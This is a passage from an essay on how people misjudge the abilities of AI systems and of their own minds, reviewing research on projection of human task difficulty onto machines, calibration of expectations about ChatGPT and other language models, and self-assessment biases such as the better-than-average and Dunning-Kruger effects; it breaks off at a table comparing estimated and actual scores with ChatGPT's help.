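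Santoro and Monin called their finding "the AI effect", but it differs from Tesler's. If intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet, people who read about AI should have rated logic and memory lower. Santoro and Monin had predicted this drop but didn't find it. The question was also about being human, and someone can think love is essential to that while judging accurately how well machines use logic.

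A preliminary survey supports this view more directly. Simmons reports that 200 people rated how capable humans and AI were at each of the 20 traits, and rated humans higher on all of them. The gap was small for the shared traits, but those included doing computations, which machines had done better than people for decades. The respondents may have taken "computations" to mean more than arithmetic, and they were rating capability, not predicting scores. Even so, people who generally overrate machines seem unlikely to rate humans above them at computations.

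Experiments on art can isolate the bias better, because the researcher can keep the work the same and change only the label. *Defending humankind* (2023) reports four experiments with 1,708 participants, in which people liked an artwork less and judged it less creative when it was labeled as AI-made. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative. Someone might reasonably value a painting more because a person struggled to make it, but judging the same painting less creative because of its label is harder to justify, unless "creative" describes how the artist worked.

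People don't always respond to machines by defending human uniqueness. *AI-induced dehumanization* found in experiments that contact with humanlike machines can make people see others as less human. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities no human has, perhaps because people then saw it as different from themselves.

### Is human intelligence general?

Some researchers think that people overestimate the breadth of their own intelligence. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, told a podcast in late 2025 that people think of themselves as general, "but it's simply an illusion", according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence complete BS*. He said people believe this because they can't imagine the tasks they can't do.

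LeCun supports this with a thought experiment, which *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes at length. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them at birth and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. All the information would still reach the brain, but signals from neighbouring points in the scene would no longer arrive next to each other. LeCun is confident that the child would never learn to see as well as other people, because the brain's wiring relies on neighbouring points staying together. If he is right, human vision is a specialised skill that only works on signals arranged in the right way.

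People also do badly at some real tasks. The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Yampolskiy also quotes, gives the example of planning a route through a set of points. People are good at finding a short route, but when asked to find the longest one, they do worse than a crude rule that always goes to the farthest point. Machines can estimate someone's age, or whether they smoke, from a photograph of the back of the eye, and can recover passwords from the sound of typing.

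Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, turned such examples into an argument that humans are not general intelligences:

1. An agent is general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn.
2. Machines can learn some things that no unaided human can.
3. Therefore humans are not general.

The conclusion follows, but it depends mostly on the first step, which sets a standard so high that perhaps nothing can meet it. According to the "no free lunch" theorem, any two problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, so a method that is good at some problems has to be bad at others. Yampolskiy thinks that an AI could escape this by choosing among many methods. But a procedure for choosing among methods is itself a method, so the theorem covers it too. It is safer to conclude only that human abilities are broader than those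 of other animals but narrower than the range of tasks that some machine could learn.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Who is right doesn't matter for surveys that define AGI by what people can do, because a machine can match people across most cognitive work even if people are specialists. It matters more to someone who imagines that the human mind can learn anything, and so expects a machine to do more than any person could.

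LeCun accepts only half of this view, because he thinks people overrate both their own minds and today's chatbots. At Davos in January 2026, he said that large language models were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026).

### Bias or discovery?

People who stop treating chess as a sign of intelligence may have learned that it is poor evidence of broader ability in machines, though reasonable evidence of it in people. A person who plays chess well has usually shown that they can learn, concentrate and plan, and can use those abilities elsewhere. Deep Blue played better than any person, but its programmers would have had to rewrite it completely before it could play another game. Someone who stops using chess as a test for this reason is not unfairly changing the standard, just as a doctor is not when they stop using a blood test that keeps finding disease in healthy patients.

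This reply works only if the machine lacks what the test was supposed to reveal, and researchers can check whether it does. Millière and Rathkopf imagine one program that has memorised a giant table of sums and another that has learned a general method of addition. Researchers can tell them apart by testing them on new sums, because the first program will fail on any that are missing from its table. A critic would then be justified in saying that the first program can't add, but saying the same of the second merely because people add in a different way would be what Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism".

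Buckner discusses critics who denied that neural networks do any "real" learning because, they said, a real learner can back up what it has learned with formal definitions and proofs. By that standard, children don't learn to walk or talk. The critics presumably think that children do learn, so they were asking more of machines than of people.

The timing of an objection also matters. A critic who says in advance which result would change their mind, then adds a condition after the machine succeeds, needs to point to a failure that justifies the new condition. The programmers Bolter described had called chess too specialised before any machine beat the champion, so they were not changing their standard after the fact. Their objection was also specific enough that later machines could overcome it. Neural networks have since learned to play dozens of different games without any change to their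 learning algorithms, so anyone who wants to dismiss them needs a better objection than the charge of specialisation that worked against Deep Blue.

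## The view that the error has no fixed direction

Ada Lovelace thought that the same people could first overrate a machine and then underrate it. In 1843 she published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She begins Note G, which the website Classics in the History of Psychology reproduces, by warning that people often first overrate whatever strikes them as interesting or remarkable in a new subject. When they later find out that they expected too much, they undervalue it "by a sort of natural reaction."

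Lovelace corrected both kinds of error. In Note G she told readers who expected too much that the engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. In Note E she addressed readers who expected too little, who supposed that a machine that gave its results in numbers could only do arithmetic. She explained that it could also handle letters and other symbols, and so do algebra.

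Her remark describes a swing over time, but defenders of the mixed view today more often say that people make both errors at once, on different tasks. They blame projection, which leads people to expect too much of a machine on some tasks they find easy and too little on some they find hard.

### A model made for people

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, turned this explanation into a formal model. It describes someone who is trying to work out how good a solver is, where the solver may be a person or a machine. The solver has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and *p*(θ, δ) is the probability that the solver succeeds. The judge makes three assumptions, in which θ′ is a higher ability than θ and δ′ a greater difficulty than δ:

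1. Abler solvers do at least as well on any task: *p*(θ′, δ) ≥ *p*(θ, δ).
2. Every solver does at least as well on an easier task: *p*(θ, δ) ≥ *p*(θ, δ′).
3. Successes reveal most on hard tasks, and failures reveal most on easy ones:
   - *p*(θ′, δ′) / *p*(θ, δ′) ≥ *p*(θ′, δ) / *p*(θ, δ)
   - [1 − *p*(θ′, δ′)] / [1 − *p*(θ, δ′)] ≥ [1 − *p*(θ′, δ)] / [1 − *p*(θ, δ)]

The third assumption is common sense about exams. Nearly everyone passes an easy question, so a pass reveals little, but able students hardly ever fail one, so a failure is a bad sign. On a hard question, a pass is impressive and a failure is forgivable. (Dreyfuss and Raux print the last inequality the other way round. That would make failing the hard question the worse sign, which contradicts their own prediction.)

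All this works well for people. The trouble starts when the judge has to decide how difficult a task is for a machine. If δ<sub>H</sub> is the difficulty for people and δ<sub>A</sub> the difficulty for the AI, the judge uses

λδ<sub>H</sub> + (1 − λ)δ<sub>A</sub>

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the degree of projection. Someone with λ = 0 knows what the machine finds hard. Someone with λ = 1 assumes that it finds hard exactly what people do. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula from a judge who starts from human difficulty and adjusts it after a vague impression of what the machine finds hard. The vaguer the impression, the closer λ is to 1. They therefore decline to call projection a bias, since it may be the best that a person with so little information can do.

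### One machine, two wrong impressions

In an invented example, a person thinks a new machine is equally likely to be weak or strong at solving questions, and assumes that questions that are harder for people are always harder for the machine. In fact, the machine gets 60% of questions right, no matter how hard people find them.

| Chance of a right answer | Easy question | Medium question | Hard question |
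|---|---|---|---|
| Weak solver | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Strong solver | 95% | 80% | 60% |
| What the person expects at first | 82.5% | 60% | 35% |
| The machine | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Before seeing any of the machine's answers, the person overrates it on easy questions, underrates it on hard ones, and is exactly right about it on medium ones.

Now suppose the machine's first question is hard and it answers correctly. A strong solver would get it right 60% of the time and a weak one 10%, so the probability that the machine is strong rises from 50% to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1), or about 86%. The person now expects it to get 74% of medium questions right, which is 14 points too high.

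Suppose instead that the machine fails an easy question first. A strong solver would fail 5% of the time and a weak one 30%, so the probability that the machine is strong drops to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.3), or about 14%. The person now expects it to answer 46% of medium questions correctly, which is 14 points too low. A success on an easy question or a failure on a hard one would have changed this estimate less, to 63% or 52% respectively.

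The person's calculations are correct throughout. Whether they end up overrating or underrating the machine depends on which answer they happened to see first.

### What people expected of ChatGPT

To test the model, Dreyfuss and Raux needed a machine whose failures did not depend on how hard people found a problem, and in August 2023 they found one in ChatGPT 3.5. They gave ChatGPT and adults online 414 multiple-choice maths problems from an international school test, ranging from fourth grade to high school. They measured each problem's difficulty by the share of people who got it wrong. ChatGPT got 82% right, compared with 67% for people, but it failed about a fifth of the problems at every level of difficulty, including some that almost every adult could solve.

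Another 911 participants then predicted ChatGPT's results, and 222 predicted those of a randomly chosen person. Each tried ten problems and estimated the percentage chance that ChatGPT or the person had answered each one correctly, with a small bonus for accuracy. Predictions for ChatGPT fell from around 90% on the easiest problems to about 65% on the hardest, while its real success rate stayed near 80%. Participants therefore overrated it by roughly ten points on the easiest problems and underrated it by roughly fifteen on the hardest.

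Their average prediction was 80%, almost exactly right. A researcher who had asked only for ChatGPT's total score would have concluded that people judge its ability very accurately.

Predictions for people fell more steeply, from about 85% to 30%, but less steeply than people's actual performance. Participants underestimated other people on the easiest problems and overestimated them on the hardest, the reverse of their errors about ChatGPT.

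Projection may not be the only reason expectations of ChatGPT fell with difficulty, since a participant who has just been stumped by a problem might give a cautious number for any solver. The next part of the experiment makes it less likely that such caution is the full explanation. Participants made a prediction about one hard problem, saw whether ChatGPT had solved a different problem, and then predicted again for the first. Predictions rose more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one, and fell more after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one. Caution about the first problem can't explain this, because that problem was the same both times. The effect was stronger for successes, with each extra ten points of difficulty adding about 1.6 points to the rise after a success but reducing the fall after a failure by only about 0.8 points.

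### All or nothing

If someone who projects human difficulty completely onto a machine sees it beat people on hard problems, they infer that it has more ability than people and so must beat them on easy problems too. If they see it do worse than people on easy problems, they conclude that it is worse at everything. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that in their model such a person never settles on using the machine for only one kind of task, even when that would be best.

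They tested this with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of each, so the best plan was to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Participants first practised on 60 problems, choosing a person or the AI for each and seeing whether the one they chose solved it. They then decided whether a person or the AI would do a final ten problems from each set.

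For 59 participants, the AI was called "Morgan" and had a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. For the other 58, it was a "black box" without human features, which Dreyfuss and Raux expected to weaken projection. In the Morgan group, 34% gave the AI everything, compared with 15% in the black-box group. More people in the black-box group also chose the best plan, 73% compared with 55%.

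The mistake lowered the expected score only slightly. Someone who gave the AI everything could expect 13.2 right answers out of 20, compared with 14.4 under the best plan. The finding about the best plan is less secure than the one about giving the AI everything. In an earlier version with 309 participants, the black box reduced the share who gave the AI everything but did not make the best plan more common. Dreyfuss and Raux concluded that many participants had not realised which set was harder for people, so they repeated the experiment with the sets labelled "grade school" and "high school". Their explanation is reasonable, but they thought of it after seeing the first result.

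In an extension of the model, the machine improves over time. People who project are slow to adopt it but then use it even for tasks that people still do better. This is nearly the reverse of Lovelace's sequence, in which people start out too enthusiastic.

### Mistakes no person would make

Projection can also apply to the kind of mistake a machine makes. Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData, matches each question to an answer that people have checked. Its answers are nearly always sound, but sometimes they answer a different question. When a parent asks which car seat to buy, a reply about where in the car to install one is as useless as a reply about the best brand of baby food, but the baby food reply is much stranger because a distracted person might have given the other one.

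Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 parents and expectant parents five real exchanges with the chatbot Dewey. The first three answers were useful, and the last two were useless. Half the participants saw useless answers that other parents had rated as understandable mistakes, and half saw strange ones. The strange mistakes reduced participants' expectations of Dewey by 80% more than the understandable ones did, and their trust by 75% more. Afterwards, 39% of those who had seen strange mistakes chose a link to Dewey over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Within three weeks, 1.3% of those who had seen strange mistakes (about 6 people) had used Dewey, compared with 3.3% of the others (about 15).

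The experiment shows that people care how human a mistake looks, but it is weaker evidence that they are wrong to care. A program that confuses car seats with baby food might well be worse at matching questions than one that confuses two questions about car seats. Dreyfuss and Raux reply that Dewey measures similarity in its own way, so a mistake that looks bizarre to a parent may have been a near miss by the program's measure. They add that most of its answers are very useful. Participants who gave up on Dewey therefore probably underrated it, but the experiment didn't test whether chatbots that make strange mistakes are worse overall than chatbots that make understandable ones.

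### From one answer to the next

People use chatbots for much more than maths problems. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) collected 18,972 judgements to study how people generalise across 79 tasks, from law to logic puzzles. Participants estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. When the questions were paired randomly, most people didn't change their minds, and those changes that did occur were more often because of a wrong answer than a right one. Success on a simple question did little to raise expectations on a complex one, while failure lowered them, as the ability model predicts.

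Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can do worse in practice if its strengths don't follow the pattern users expect. Suppose two models can do all arithmetic, and one of them can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A user tries both and decides the first is good for arithmetic and the second for all mathematics. The second model will then make more mistakes, because the user gives it single-variable problems they would never have given the first.

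The researchers looked for this effect in eight models, using a program trained on the participants' judgements to predict what people would believe. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a user needed to be only 50% sure of a right answer before relying on a model, but worst when the user had to be 99% sure. Scores at the 99% level ranged only from 0.379 to 0.392, however, so they are only weak evidence that stronger models mislead people more.

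Several results suggest that people judge machines as they judge each other, but judge people more accurately. In a small comparison on chemistry and logic questions, Vafa and colleagues found that participants' expectations were better calibrated for people than for language models. In MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* (2024), Rambachan attributed the difference to the models' lack of human patterns of expertise and suggested that people might improve with practice. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports that people's own preferences swayed their predictions of an AI's choices about as much as their predictions of another person's, but that their predictions for the AI were less accurate.

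It is less clear how far an impression spreads. Kelly and colleagues found that people expect an AI's different abilities to go together, even after seeing evidence that they don't, but most of Vafa's participants drew no conclusion about one question from another. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that people generalise between subjects they see as related, such as maths and physics, but not from maths to literature.

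In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) directly measured how expectations of an assistant carry over from one task to the next. In a preregistered experiment, 240 people used one simulated assistant for three unrelated tasks, in varying order. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. After each of ten rounds per task, participants saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time. Participants whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate 3 to 4 points higher. They then revised their estimates about half as fast as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence.

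If one person finishes a task thinking the assistant is 80% accurate and another finishes thinking it is 40% accurate, they will start the next task 12 to 16 points apart. Experience with pictures would raise someone's expectations for grammar, and experience with grammar would lower their expectations for pictures. Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between tasks as irrational. That seems too strict, because the assistant was the same each time, and a tool that does one job well often does others well. But in this experiment the assistant's accuracy depended only on the task, so anyone who relied on that rule of thumb was bound to misjudge it.

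### What the view predicts

The claim predicts that people's guesses about machines will mostly be too high, and the opposite view predicts that they will mostly be too low. A mixed view that predicts only that errors will vary is hard to refute, since almost any results would fit it. Human projection makes the more specific prediction that people will overrate a machine on tasks that are harder for it than for people, and underrate it on tasks that are easier for it. That prediction would have failed if participants had overrated ChatGPT as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

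It follows that researchers can get either result by choosing their tasks. A quiz full of problems that people find easy but ChatGPT 3.5 sometimes failed would have shown that people overrate machines, and a quiz of hard problems would have shown the opposite.

But projection explains only how people's expectations change with difficulty, not how high they are overall. If people expect a machine to solve 90% of easy problems and 65% of hard ones, they overrate a machine that solves 60% at every level of difficulty and underrate one that solves 95%. In the model, the overall level of expectations depends on what people believe about the machine's ability before they see it work, and Dreyfuss and Raux do not specify those beliefs. People could therefore project human difficulty onto machines and still overrate them on average, as the claim says, or underrate them, as the opposite view says.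 The theory also does not cover whether people underrate their own minds.

Overrating and underrating an AI may do unequal harm, even when the two errors balance out on average. In the formal model of *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, workers who overrate an AI can put in so little effort that a larger AI makes the joint results worse. Workers who underrate it still gain from a larger AI, but more slowly.

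### Do newer machines fail where people fail?

People misjudged ChatGPT 3.5 because they assumed it would struggle with the tasks people find hard, when its failures were unrelated to human difficulty. If newer models do struggle with the same tasks as people, this assumption will mislead people less.

The evidence is mixed, but most of it points to some overlap between how people and language models perform. *HUME* (2025) compared them on 19 combinations of task and language and found an average correlation of 0.52 between their scores, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. For GPT-5 it was 0.47. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that larger models were more likely to rank seven kinds of tricky sentence as people do. The correlation for OpenAI's o4-mini was 0.93, though seven is a small number to rank.

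Training seems to matter as well as size. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* (2026) tested small models on deliberately confusing computer code. The success of models trained to reason step by step correlated with people's success at 0.30 to 0.47, while for other models the correlation was close to zero. However, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that, on most sets of questions, human-based measures of difficulty had little or no relation to which questions were hard for models. Some of those measures, such as question length, only roughly indicate how many people would fail, so this result is weaker evidence.

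*KCSAT-ML* (Park, Kim and Kim, 2026) offers the closest comparison with the ChatGPT experiment. It used 339 maths problems from South Korea's university entrance exam, with error rates from hundreds of thousands of test takers. Those error rates explained 27% of the variation in how often models solved a problem when they had to answer immediately, and 18% when they could reason at length. For ChatGPT 3.5, human difficulty had explained 0.2%. Part of the increase may come from Park and colleagues' averaging over many models, which reduces the effect of chance in any single answer.

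Models also differ in which problems they fail. Park and colleagues found that of two models with nearly the same score, one could fail on the problems that people also found hard, while the other solved the hardest problems and failed on easier ones. A user who has learned where one chatbot fails may therefore have to learn this again for another. Extra reasoning sometimes caused errors. Qwen3-VL-32B got 11 of the 204 easier problems wrong after reasoning at length, though it had solved them when it answered at once.

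The strongest models in the study made too few mistakes for such patterns to show much. With time to reason, GPT-5.1 solved 93.2% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 99.4%, missing about two of the 339. Someone who expects Gemini 3 Pro to struggle with the problems most students get wrong will underrate it on nearly all of them, and can't overrate it by much on the easy ones because it rarely gets those wrong.

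## Do people underrate their own minds?

Projection may explain errors about machines, but it doesn't explain how people judge themselves. Psychologists have studied self-judgment for decades, usually in experiments without machines, and their two best-known findings count against the claim that people underrate their own minds. People tend to rate themselves above average, and those who do worst on a test tend to overrate themselves most.

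### Better than the average person

In the 1970s, about a million American students rated themselves when they took the SAT, a test for university applicants. Some 70% thought they were above average in leadership, and 85% in getting along with others. In a survey at the University of Nebraska, 94% of the faculty called themselves above-average teachers. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled published findings of this kind from 291 samples and 965,307 people.

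The effect size was the average gap between how people rated themselves and how they rated the average person, divided by the gap's standard deviation, a measure of how much the gap varies from person to person. It came to 0.78, which means that about 78% of people would rate themselves above average if the gaps followed a bell curve. The effect was larger for personality traits such as kindness (0.89) than for abilities (0.51, or about 70% of people).

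Most people can be above average if a few are far below it, just as nearly everyone has more than the average number of legs. But only half can be in the top half, and studies that asked people for their percentile rank still found that they rated themselves too highly, with an effect size of 0.62. People also seem to believe their ratings, since those who rate themselves above average will bet money on outranking others in a test.

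The evidence is weaker for abilities, which matter most to the claim. Journals may prefer to publish striking results. When Zell and colleagues assumed the most severe form of this bias, the effect for abilities shrank from 0.51 to 0.09, while the overall effect fell only to 0.50.

People can rank themselves above others and still underrate the human mind. A woman may think her memory is better than her neighbours', yet underestimate everyone's memory, including her own. *Do opinion leaders know more?* reports a similar pattern in a German survey, in which 2,022 people judged nine statements about agriculture. About 70% thought they had got more right than half the population, as did 52% of the 579 respondents whom the researchers classed as underconfident.

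### The worst performers

In 1999 the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave students a test of logical reasoning. Students in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile but on average placed themselves at the 68th. Those in the top quarter underrated their rank, though by less. Kruger and Dunning thought that the lack of skill that causes people's mistakes also keeps them from noticing those mistakes. Someone who doesn't know the rules of grammar, for example, will write ungrammatical sentences and won't notice that anything is wrong with them.

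This pattern, which became famous as the "Dunning-Kruger effect", could arise without any double burden. Suppose that nobody has any idea how well they did, and everyone guesses the 60th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true ranks average about 12, will overrate themselves by about 48 points, while the top quarter, whose true ranks average about 88, will underrate themselves by about 28. This happens even though the people at the bottom know no less about themselves than anyone else. Luck exaggerates the pattern, because some people land in the bottom quarter after an unlucky day, which makes an accurate estimate of their usual ability look inflated.

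In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested the double burden with 151 current and former university students. Each solved 48 puzzles that measured their skill, then another 90, rating their confidence after every answer. Measuring skill on separate puzzles reduced the influence of luck. Weaker students were less confident than stronger ones, as they should have been, and they used the information they had equally well when judging their own answers. Differences in performance accounted for almost all of the Dunning-Kruger pattern.

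The dispute over the Dunning–Kruger effect continues. Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths concluded in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence* that low performers really are less sensitive to evidence about how they are doing. In *The Psychologist*, Dunning's critics quote him as insisting that the pattern "remains regardless of what may be producing it".

Dunning's reply is fair, because people at the bottom did think they had done better than they had, whatever the reason. But if everyone had guessed the 50th percentile, the errors at the top and bottom would have cancelled out. People overrate themselves on average only because their typical guess is above the 50th percentile, which is the better-than-average effect again. The Dunning-Kruger pattern therefore adds little to the case against the claim that people underrate their own minds.

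### Easy tasks and hard tasks

Kruger also found limits to this optimism. In another 1999 study, he asked students to rank themselves against their classmates on eight abilities. If they had judged accurately, their average ranking for each ability would have been close to the 50th percentile.

| Ability | Average percentile students gave themselves |
|---|---|
| Driving | 65.4 |
| Riding a bicycle | 64.0 |
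| Saving money | 61.5 |
| Using a mouse | 58.8 |
| Telling jokes | 46.5 |
| Playing chess | 27.8 |
| Juggling | 26.5 |
| Programming | 24.8 |

Korbmacher, Kwan and Feldman (2022), in *Both better and worse than others depending on difficulty*, repeated the study with 756 American online workers and found the same pattern. They also gave some participants easier or harder versions of the abilities. People tended to place themselves above average on the easier versions, such as juggling two balls, and below average on the harder ones, such as juggling four.

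Kruger's explanation was that people think mostly about their own skill and neglect everyone else's. Someone who keeps dropping the balls when juggling decides that they are worse than most people, and forgets that most people would drop them too. Moore and Healy describe a study in which students gave themselves, on average, a 6% chance of beating a fellow student in a quiz on the native plants of the Amazon, when their true chances must have averaged about 50%.

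These are errors about rank. Errors about scores tend to go the other way, and Moore and Healy's model shows how both can arise even when people reason sensibly. Before a quiz, a student expects everyone to score about *m*. Afterwards, she has a rough feeling, *y*, about how she did. Three things vary:

- *v<sub>S</sub>* is how much quizzes vary in difficulty.
- *v<sub>L</sub>* is how much people's scores vary on the same quiz.
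- *v<sub>E</sub>* is how much her feeling about her own score tends to err.

She should combine what she expected with what she feels, so each of her estimates has the form

*w* × *m* + (1 − *w*) × *y*

where *w* is the weight she gives to her expectation. For her own score, *w* = *v<sub>E</sub>* / (*v<sub>S</sub>* + *v<sub>L</sub>* + *v<sub>E</sub>*). For other people's scores, *w* = (*v<sub>L</sub>* + *v<sub>E</sub>*) / (*v<sub>S</sub>* + *v<sub>L</sub>* + *v<sub>E</sub>*). The second weight is larger because her feeling about her own performance is weaker evidence about theirs. (Moore and Healy print the larger weight for her own score. That must be a slip, since she would then distrust her feeling even if it were never wrong.)

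For example, let *m* = 5, *v<sub>S</sub>* = 5, *v<sub>L</sub>* = 3 and *v<sub>E</sub>* = 2. The weights are then 0.2 for her own score and 0.5 for other people's. Suppose everyone gets 9 out of 10 on an easy quiz and 1 out of 10 on a hard one, and her feeling about her own score is correct both times.

| | Easy quiz | Hard quiz |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone's actual score | 9 | 1 |
| Her estimate of her own score | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 9 = 8.2 | 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |
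| Her estimate of other people's scores | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 9 = 7 | 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3 |
| Error about her own score | −0.8 | +0.8 |
| Her believed lead over others (actual lead: 0) | +1.2 | −1.2 |

The test-taker underestimates her score on the easy quiz but thinks she beat everyone else, and she overestimates her score on the hard quiz but thinks she came last.

Moore and Healy tested the model's predictions about scores by giving 82 people 18 ten-question trivia quizzes. On easy quizzes, people scored 8.86 on average and believed they had scored 8.64. On hard ones, they scored 0.71 and believed they had scored 1.50. On medium quizzes, their estimates were almost exactly right. Part of the larger error on hard quizzes may arise because someone who got no questions right can't underestimate their score.

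Most everyday mental tasks are easy for people, so by this account they should often underestimate how well they do them, which favours the claim. They also tend to overestimate how long quick tasks will take them. But on the easy quizzes, they underestimated their scores by only about a fifth of a question out of ten.

Some underestimates are larger. The students who predicted how much AI would raise their test scores also underestimated those scores, by more than 13 percentage points in the control group. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted how many of six final-test questions they would get right. Those who had worked without AI underestimated their scores by an average of 0.93 questions, compared with 0.53 for those who had used an AI assistant with no further support. The model doesn't explain where expectations come from, and people who expect too little of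 themselves will underestimate even a middling score.

### What more effort would add

People seem especially likely to underrate what they could achieve by continuing. In *A Stability Bias in Human Memory* (2009), Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork told participants that they would study a list of word pairs between one and four times before a memory test, then asked them to predict how many words they would remember. Across 12 experiments, participants expected extra rounds of study to help little or not at all, but their scores rose a great deal. When Kornell and Bjork asked them directly, participants said that studying helps people learn, but they didn't apply this belief to their own predictions.

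The same habit can also make people overrate their memory. Earlier experiments found that people neglect how much they will forget. Kornell and Bjork concluded that people treat their memory as if it will stay roughly as it is now, so they underestimate both how much they will learn by studying and how much they will forget after they stop.

The psychologists Brian Lucas and Loran Nordgren reported a similar error about creative work in *People Underestimate the Value of Persistence for Creative Performance* (2015). In one experiment, 24 university students spent ten minutes listing things to eat or drink at a Thanksgiving dinner. They predicted that they would think of about 10 more in another ten minutes, but they thought of about 15. Lucas and Nordgren attribute the error to how difficult the task feels. Ideas come more slowly after the first few minutes, and people take this as a sign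 that they are running out.

Someone who gives up on a problem after five minutes and hands it to a chatbot may have correctly judged their progress so far but underestimated what they would have thought of in the next five.

People could also easily underrate their memory for pictures. In *Visual Long-Term Memory Has a Massive Storage Capacity for Object Details* (2008), Timothy Brady and colleagues showed 14 adults pictures of 2,500 objects for three seconds each. Participants then saw pairs of pictures and had to choose the one they had seen before. They chose correctly 92% of the time when the other picture showed a new kind of object, and 87% of the time when it showed the same object in a different state or pose. Most people would probably guess lower, but the experiment measured only how much people remembered, not how much they expected to.

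### Skills that people can't describe

The philosopher Michael Polanyi gave a reason why people might overlook much of what their minds do. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". A person can recognise a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how. Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. If people judge how much a task demands by listing the steps they are aware of, they will leave out the tacit part.

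Experts leave a lot out when they describe what they do. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Richard Clark and colleagues asked trauma surgeons to describe how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through a damaged artery in the leg. The researchers compared these descriptions with a fuller one they had obtained from another surgeon through a structured interview. The unaided surgeons omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decision steps.

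The study included only ten surgeons, and some may have skipped steps they thought too obvious to mention. It also does not show that surgeons underrate how well they operate. A surgeon could know exactly how many of her patients recover and still have a poor idea of how many decisions she makes in an operation. That error matters when someone asks whether a machine could do her job, because a machine that followed her description would miss most of those decisions.

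The roboticist Hans Moravec thought that people underrate abilities that everyone has. In *Mind Children* (1988), he used evolution to explain what is now called Moravec's paradox, that computers could match adults at checkers more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving around. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and natural selection has made these skills so efficient that people don't notice the work involved. Abstract reasoning is recent, so people are still bad at it and find it hard.

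Researchers have underestimated how hard vision is, as Moravec's paradox would suggest. In 1966 Seymour Papert, the critic of Dreyfus mentioned earlier, planned for a group of MIT students to build a significant part of a visual system in one summer, but computer vision took decades.

But Moravec's paradox rests on selected examples. Some tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as adding 2 and 3, and others are hard for both, such as forecasting the weather two months ahead. These examples get left out because nobody calls them a paradox. To find out whether machines generally struggle where people don't, researchers would have to choose tasks without knowing in advance how hard they are for either. The comparisons closest to this mostly found that language models and people tend to struggle with the same questions. But they used written tasks, and Moravec was writing mainly about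 bodies and senses. Even if the paradox isn't a reliable rule about machines, it may still describe how people judge themselves.

People can also underrate what a human could know. In the Loebner Prize, a contest based on Turing's imitation game, judges questioned several hidden programs and people. At the first contest, in 1991, Cynthia Clay was one of the hidden people and answered questions about Shakespeare. Three of the ten judges took her for a computer, at least one because they thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. Huma Shah and Odette Henry later named this mistake the confederate effect, because the organisers called the hidden people "confederates".

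The judges set the human standard too low here, but this is only one case, and they were rating a stranger, not themselves. They might have rated their own knowledge accurately and not known any Shakespeare experts. They also knew that some of the hidden players were programs, so a computer was a reasonable guess for a player with an unusually good memory for text.

### When a tool does part of the work

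Tools make it harder for people to judge their own abilities because they have to work out how much of a result was theirs. In *Searching for Explanations* (2015), Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil asked some participants to look up answers online to questions such as how a zip works, while others answered without the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated subjects, such as the weather, without outside help. Those who had searched online rated themselves higher.

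The difference persisted when the comparison group read the same explanations without having to search for them, and even when the searches turned up nothing useful. Fisher and colleagues concluded that searchers confuse what they can look up with what they know. But they compared the two groups' ratings only with each other, not with how well participants could explain anything. The difference could mean that searching made people overrate themselves, or that it corrected a tendency to underrate themselves.

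In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had participants' actual scores to compare with their estimates. They gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test, with ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) on the same screen. Participants had to consult it at least once for each problem. Afterwards, they estimated how many problems they had solved with its help, how many it would have solved alone, and how many they would have solved without it.

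| | Average estimate | Actual average |
|---|---|---|
| Participants using ChatGPT | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participants without help | 11.6 | 9.5 |

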